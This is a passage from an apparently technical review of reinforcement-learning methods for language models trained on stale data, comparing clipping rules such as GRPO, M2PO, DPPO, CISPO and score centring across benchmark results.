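*Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) tested whether old data lack useful information or clipping discards it. The experiment trained on responses that were at least 256 updates old, with GRPO's clip switched off. The unclipped run learned faster than clipped GRPO and sometimes matched a run on fresh data before it collapsed, so the old responses evidently still contained enough to learn from.

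Clipping affected 1.22% of tokens on average when Qwen2.5-32B trained on the old data, compared with 0.05% on fresh data. In a sample of 90 million tokens from a smaller model, the average entropy rose as the ratio moved away from 1. The words that clipping removed most often included "First", "Thus" and "verify". This supports MiniMax's complaint about clipping and suggests that staleness makes the problem worse.

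Their method, Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization (M2PO), sets a limit on the average squared log-ratio:

$$M_2=\frac1N\sum_{t}(\log r_t)^2$$

$M_2$ is the average squared log-ratio over tokens whose probability has moved in the direction of their advantage, the only tokens PPO can clip. If $M_2$ exceeds 0.04, the algorithm drops tokens one at a time, starting with the largest squared log-ratio, until $M_2$ falls to 0.04 or below. The remaining tokens keep their ordinary ratios as weights.

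A value of 0.04 corresponds to typical ratios of about 0.82 and 1.22, close to PPO's usual range, but M2PO applies this limit to the average across tokens. If the correct response in the running example were the whole batch, M2PO would drop its fourth token, because the average for tokens 2 and 4 is about 0.60. In a large batch where all other eligible tokens had a ratio of 1.05, about 3% of eligible tokens could have a ratio of 3.00 before M2PO dropped any.

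A batch average of plain log-ratios, a common estimate of the KL divergence, would be a poor test because the logs of ratios such as 3 and 1/3 cancel, while the squares of those logs add up. One weakness of M2PO is that an extreme token can pass if few others in the batch are extreme. It also leaves high ratios in bad responses untouched, so the wrong response's fourth token keeps its weight of 8.00.

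A theorem bounds the chi-square divergence, the average of $(r-1)^2$, by $R^2M_2$, where $M_2$ is the second moment and all ratios lie between $1/R$ and $R$. With $M_2=0.04$, the bound is 0.36 for $R=3$, but a single ratio of 40 raises it to 64, so the theorem gives little protection against the outliers that matter.

### A limit on how much probability moves

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), the method of Qi and colleagues, replaces the ratio test with a distance between two next-token distributions. One such distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over the vocabulary. It is related to the importance ratio by

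$$D_{\text{TV}}(\mu,\pi)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\mu}\big[|r_t-1|\big]$$

PPO compares $|r_t-1|$ with $\varepsilon$ for the sampled token, so it estimates the average of $|r_t-1|$ over all possible tokens from a single sample. DPPO drops a token only if its ratio has moved in the direction of its advantage and the distance between the old and current policies' next-token distributions exceeds a threshold $\delta$.

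Storing the whole distribution for every token would take too much memory. The simplest version therefore treats the vocabulary as two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else, which reduces the distance to $|\pi-\mu|$. The following examples use $\delta=0.1$ and assume that each token's probability has risen if its advantage is positive and fallen if it is negative.

| Probability, old to new | Ratio | Token clipping, 0.8 to 1.2 | Change in probability | DPPO |
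|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | Dropped | 0.0099 | Kept |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 3.00 | Dropped | 0.02 | Kept |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | Kept | 0.19 | Dropped |

Like DCPO, DPPO sets bounds on the ratio that vary with the token's probability. Since $|\pi-\mu|=\mu\,|r-1|$, DPPO's bounds depend on the old probability, whereas DCPO's depend on the current one. Neither method limits the weight of the tokens it keeps, so the token in the first row has a weight of 100 in DPPO's objective.

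Qi and colleagues justify the distance with a lower bound on the true improvement. For responses of up to $T$ tokens and rewards of size at most $\xi$, the improvement is at least the token objective's estimate minus $2\xi T(T-1)D_{\max}^2$, where $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation at any point. With 1,000 tokens and rewards of at most 1, the subtracted term is less than 1 only if $D_{\max}$ is below about 0.0007, and practical thresholds are far larger. The theorem therefore supports measuring distance between distributions but is little help in choosing a safe threshold.

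Their experiments show which updates destabilise training. Starting from an unstable method with no clipping, they dropped only tokens in bad responses whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5. At most 0.5% of updates met this condition, yet dropping them stabilised training, while a threshold of 0.8 did not. Any token that loses 0.5 of its probability also has a ratio of 0.5 or less, so ordinary token clipping around the same policy would have dropped it too. The test therefore shows that some limit on penalties is essential, but not that a distance works better than a ratio.

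The case for the distance rests more on learning speed. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training was markedly faster without the clip for tokens with an old probability below 0.1. Removing only the upper bound preserved entropy but sped up training little, while removing only the lower bound sped up early progress before entropy fell and performance declined. Removing both bounds worked best. In larger runs on five model configurations, DPPO did better than GRPO and CISPO, and on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base it did better without routing replay than the other two did with it. A version of DPPO that tracked the 20 most probable tokens performed about as well as the simple one.

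*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) points out that DPPO still takes the direction of movement from the sampled token's ratio. That direction can be wrong. Suppose three tokens had probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70 and now have 0.11, 0.50 and 0.39. The first token's ratio is above 1, so rewarding it seems to move the policy further from the old one. But a small gradient step on the logits would take most of the extra probability from the second token, which has risen too far, and the KL divergence from the old policy would fall. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which treats PPO, DAPO and DPPO as special cases of one method, found that results were also highly sensitive to the choice of divergence and how it was estimated.

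KLip-PPO, which describes PPO's clip as a per-token KL penalty, is also consistent with these tests. Token clipping, M2PO and DPPO all apply a penalty that exactly cancels the gradient of the tokens they drop, and no penalty to the rest. They differ only in which tokens they penalize. Colletti and Holzinger did not test softer penalties, so their work does not show which penalty shape suits stale text.

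### Up to eight updates behind

A short lag does little harm and can save a lot of time. The ScaleRL study by Khatri and colleagues compared two asynchronous set-ups. The first generated a large batch and split it into as many as eight updates. The second, PipelineRL, sent new parameters to the generators after every update, even in the middle of a response. The generators kept their cached results for earlier tokens, so the rest of the response depended partly on an older model's calculations. Training paused if it got more than a set number of updates ahead of the generators.

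Both set-ups approached a similar ceiling, but PipelineRL needed less compute because its processors spent less time idle. A maximum lead of eight updates worked best. The runs compared CISPO, GSPO and DAPO only at that setting, so they provide little evidence about which rule tolerates lag. They do show that CISPO can train without a token mask for a very long time on data up to eight updates old.

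### Sixty-four updates behind

Bai and colleagues tested the rules on much older data in six interactive tasks, from online shopping to survival games. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on responses from a policy that they replaced only every 64 updates. Generation used 8-bit numbers and training used 16-bit ones, which added some mismatch between the two. Their truncated baseline is CISPO's update with a cap of 5, and their response mask accepts products from 0.1 to 10. The table gives average final scores over three seeds. Crafter and Craftax have their own scales, and the other scores are percentages.

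| Task | Uncapped token ratios | CISPO-style cap | Response mask | Decoupled PPO | Regularized Score Centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 40.94 | 0.00 | 47.25 | 74.81 | 74.80 |
| TextWorld Cooking | 21.77 | 19.77 | 96.95 | 99.73 | 99.95 |
| AppWorld | 6.43 | 0.00 | 7.02 | 9.36 | 14.04 |
| BabyAI | 0.13 | 0.00 | 1.71 | 1.83 | 18.06 |
| Crafter | 1.02 | 0.57 | 1.93 | 9.34 | 14.21 |
| Craftax | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.39 | 4.04 | 4.71 |

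The cap alone failed almost completely. It bounds each weight but never stops a token's probability from changing, so the probability can move far over 64 updates. The response mask did better, but its WebShop scores had a standard deviation of 40.95, which suggests that one of the three runs learned almost nothing. Decoupled PPO was the only older method that did reasonably well and consistently on WebShop, with a standard deviation of 0.28.

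Regularized Score Centering (RSC) combines a cap of 2 on the weights, a KL penalty and score centring. Marek and Ryabinin introduced score centring in 2026 to remove a bias left by capped weights. A constant added to the reward, like the baseline in the basic policy gradient, has no average effect on the gradient if the current policy generated the samples. But if the samples come from the old policy $\mu$ and all weights are fixed at 1, the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ for the logit of token $a$ is $\mu(a)-\pi_\theta(a)$. A positive constant then moves the policy towards $\mu$, and a negative constant moves it further away.

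GRPO's advantages average zero over a group of responses, but not at each point within a response. Once a solution has gone wrong, the expected advantage is negative whatever token comes next, and the push away from the old policy begins. Score centring subtracts the average:

$$g_t=A\Big(\hat r_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[\hat r(a)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)\big]\Big)-\beta\,r_t\log r_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t)$$

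Here $\hat r$ is the capped ratio. The trainer estimates the expectation from 128 extra tokens drawn from the old policy at the same point, so it needs no further responses. The last term is the KL penalty. With $\beta=0.01$ and the penalty's ratio also capped at 2, it changes the weight of the fourth token in the correct response by only about 0.014. But it acts on every token, including those with an advantage of zero, and always pulls the policy towards the old one.

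Centring with the cap but without the penalty scored 3.27 on Crafter and 0.30 on BabyAI. Centring with the penalty and all weights fixed at 1 scored 0.94 on Crafter and 7.32 on BabyAI. The full combination did much better than either. Bai and colleagues report no run with the cap and penalty but without centring, so the penalty might account for much of the gain by itself.

The type of task also affects how much harm a given lag does. On mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B-Base and the same 64-update interval, centring was stable without the penalty, and adding the penalty changed the final accuracy by less than one point. Bai and colleagues suggest that lag does more harm in games because an early action changes every later situation, so what followed that action under the old policy is a poor guide to what would follow it now. The two experiments also used different models, which may explain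 part of the difference.

### Hundreds of updates behind

After an initial phase that used responses from the untrained model, every response in Zheng, Zhao and Chen's main experiments was 256 to 259 updates old. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint. A dash marks a run they did not report.

| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, old data | GSPO, old data | M2PO, old data |
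|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 44.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 30.1 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | – | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | – | 52.6 |

M2PO trained on stale data roughly matched GRPO trained on fresh data, and it clipped only 0.06% of tokens on the 32-billion-parameter model. GRPO lost between 2.6 and 10.6 points when it was trained on stale data. GSPO trained stably but did no better than GRPO overall. CISPO and AReaL's decoupled clipping became unstable early in a separate test on the Llama model.

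These figures do not prove that old data are as good as new, because the table has no M2PO run on fresh data, which might have scored higher. Selecting the best checkpoint also hides any later decline. M2PO's consistent lead over GRPO on the same old data, across six models, is stronger evidence in its favor. The same threshold worked for all six, although a much larger value led to collapse.

Decoupled PPO failed here but scored well in Bai and colleagues' tests, most likely because the data differed in age. When the generating policy is replaced every 64 updates, many responses are fairly recent, and the uncapped correction factor has less time to grow. After 256 updates, a few huge factors could dominate a batch. The two studies also used different models and tasks, and neither varied the lag for decoupled PPO.

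Bai and colleagues varied the staleness of the data for score centring. On mathematics with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, centring worked better with all weights fixed at 1 than with capped ratios at intervals of 64 and 256 updates, but worse at 512. Importance weights thus became more useful as the old and current policies moved apart. The decline was easy to miss during training because the rewards came from the old policy's responses and could still look good after the current policy had started to fail.

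Training collapse may be less random than it appears. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), runs with different random seeds had nearly identical learning curves and then all collapsed in the same batch. Chance outliers would be unlikely to cause this.

### The same lag at two learning rates

The number of updates is only a rough measure of staleness, because large updates move the policy further than small ones. Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on software engineering tasks in a fully asynchronous system, with up to 1,024 attempts in progress at once. The lag in updates was similar at the two learning rates they used, but in the runs with centring and a cap, the gap between the log-probabilities of the current and generating policies was about twice as large at the higher rate. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, averaged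 over eight attempts per task.

| Method | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | Learning rate $2\times10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Uncapped token ratios | 57.08 | 0.40 |
| CISPO-style cap | 52.33 | 51.51 |
| Score centring, weights of 1 | 58.48 | 21.13 |
| Score centring with cap | 59.06 | 36.04 |
| RSC, weights of 1 | 61.14 | 47.89 |
| RSC with cap | 54.77 | 54.47 |

The cap lowered the plain method's score by almost 5 points at the lower rate, as expected from the cap's bias, but kept the run from collapsing at the higher rate. Adding the KL penalty to the capped version also lowered its score at the lower rate and raised it at the higher rate. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the fall from 57.08 to 0.40 is too large to ignore.

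*Beyond Precision*, which studies engine mismatch, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that masking and clipping can fail to prevent collapse in long runs, and proposes a learning-rate schedule instead. In the software engineering runs, halving the learning rate improved training with uncapped token ratios more than switching to any other rule did at the higher rate.
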